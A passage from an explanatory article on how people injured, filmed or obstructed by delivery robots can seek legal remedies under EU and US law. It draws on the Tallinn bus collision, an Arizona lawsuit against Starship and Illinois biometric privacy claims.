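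The passengers can claim from the bus's motor insurer, whoever caused the accident, a board member of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau explains in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. The insurer pays first and then works out who was responsible. If the robot or its operator was at fault, the insurer may recover the money from the robot's owner. Passengers don't need to understand the robot's software or know whose robot it was.

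A pedestrian whom the robot hits directly cannot claim from a bus insurer. Estonian law has treated whoever possesses a delivery robot as its driver since 2017, according to Xataka. She can therefore claim against the company, but she needs to know which one it is. The transport company said the robot had left the scene, while Starship replied that it had moved to the kerb and waited about 10 minutes. Whichever account is true, a visible registration number would help the pedestrian identify the company.

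Operators in Estonia must notify the emergency services if they can recognise that somebody is hurt, for example through a camera. In the Tallinn incident, the robot's cameras were on the street and the injured people were inside a bus. Starship said its staff had seen no rescue vehicles or police and thought the situation was clear. An operator could therefore follow the notification rule and never learn that anyone was injured. Requiring a report after every collision with a vehicle would be safer.

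An injured person can also claim against the robot's maker under product liability law, without proving carelessness. She has to prove her injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between the two. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, makes her case easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses or if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such an injury.

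The directive covers only products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. If the company bought one robot in November 2026 and an identical one in January 2027, a child's chances of proving a defect could depend on which one hit her. Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, so this difference will last for as long as those robots are in use.

If the operator is at fault, for instance because an employee steered the robot badly, the injured person generally has to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it. Xataka quotes Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, as calling the withdrawal a "strategic error".

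### An injury claim in Arizona

The United States relies more on lawsuits. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* describes Trudy Perez's claim against Starship. She alleges that in September 2023, when she was a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, a delivery robot crossed in front of her, reversed without warning as she walked behind it and knocked her down, causing permanent injuries.

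Perez claims strict product liability and negligence. For strict liability, she has to show that the robot was defective and unreasonably dangerous and that the defect injured her. For negligence, she has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. She is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. Starship denies liability. According to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, its lawyers argue that her own actions contributed to the accident and that some of her health problems predate it.

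Arizona law gives her another argument because it requires a company to have someone who actively monitors each robot and can take control. After the Tallinn collision, Starship's head of operations told ERR News that constant monitoring was "not physically possible or economically sustainable" for several thousand robots. His remark does not show whether anyone was monitoring the robot in Arizona in 2023. But under a rule like Arizona's, an injured person can simply ask in court who was watching the robot, and the company's records should show who it was, if anyone.

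### What a filmed bystander can do

In the EU, someone who thinks a robot has filmed her unlawfully can complain to the data protection authority for free. The authority can investigate and order the company to stop. She can also go to court for compensation, including for distress. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023 that claimants must prove some damage, not just a breach of the rules, although the damage need not be serious. Product liability law will not help her, because it does not treat a loss of privacy alone as damage.

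Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give written notice and obtain written consent before they collect biometric data, such as measurements of a face. PC Gamer's *Chicago man sues Home Depot, alleging it's secretly using AI facial recognition* explains that people can sue without proving actual injury, following a 2019 ruling about a boy's fingerprints. Damages are $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, according to Legal Newsline's *Cubs accused over fan face scans, with big bucks in play*.

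Two customers used this law to sue Coco and Serve on 9 October 2026. La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* reports their claims that the robots used cameras and lidar to measure their faces and hands while the men collected their orders. Neither man had chosen delivery by robot. Both companies deny collecting biometric data from customers or passers-by, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

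If a passer-by brought the same claim, consent would be a much bigger problem for the companies, because a customer could agree in an app but a robot can't get written consent from everyone on a pavement. With the earlier invented figure of 500 people a day, measuring every face could create a liability of $500,000 after one day, even at the lower rate, which is a powerful reason not to build such a robot. But the law does not treat ordinary photographs as biometric data, so the adult could not use it merely because the robot filmed him outside a clinic.

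### What a blocked wheelchair user can do

The wheelchair user has the weakest legal position because she may have neither an injury nor a complaint about data. EU equality law protects disabled people mainly at work, so on a pavement she depends on national law and the conditions in the city's permit. In the United States, she could argue under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the city has failed to keep its pavements accessible.

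| Bystander | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | Claims against the maker without proving fault, or against the operator under national law | Lawsuit for a defective product or negligence, under state law |
| Filmed | Free complaint to an authority, with compensation if she proves damage | Depends on the state, with high damages in Illinois but only for biometric data |
| Blocked | National equality law and the city's permit | Disability law, mostly against the city |

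EU law is more useful to a filmed bystander who wants an authority to investigate and cannot afford a lawyer. Illinois law is more useful to someone whose face a robot has measured, because the threat of damages may stop the company before anyone complains. Neither provides a quick remedy for someone stuck behind a robot.

A wheelchair user in a Council of Europe country can take the state to the European Court of Human Rights if national courts fail to help her, but her chances are uncertain. In *Botta v Italy* (1998), the court rejected a complaint from a disabled man who could not get to the beach at a resort, because the link with his private life was too weak. She would have a better argument if robots regularly kept her from reaching her own home. But a case would take years, so bringing one over a single four-minute delay makes little sense.

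A city can act much faster through its permits. It could let people report a blocked pavement by phone or text, giving the robot's number, and require the company to reply within two days. After three confirmed cases on the same street in a month, it could ban robots from that street until the company solved the problem (these figures are invented for illustration). The wheelchair user would have to prove only that the robot had been in her way, not how its software works or what harm the delay had caused her.
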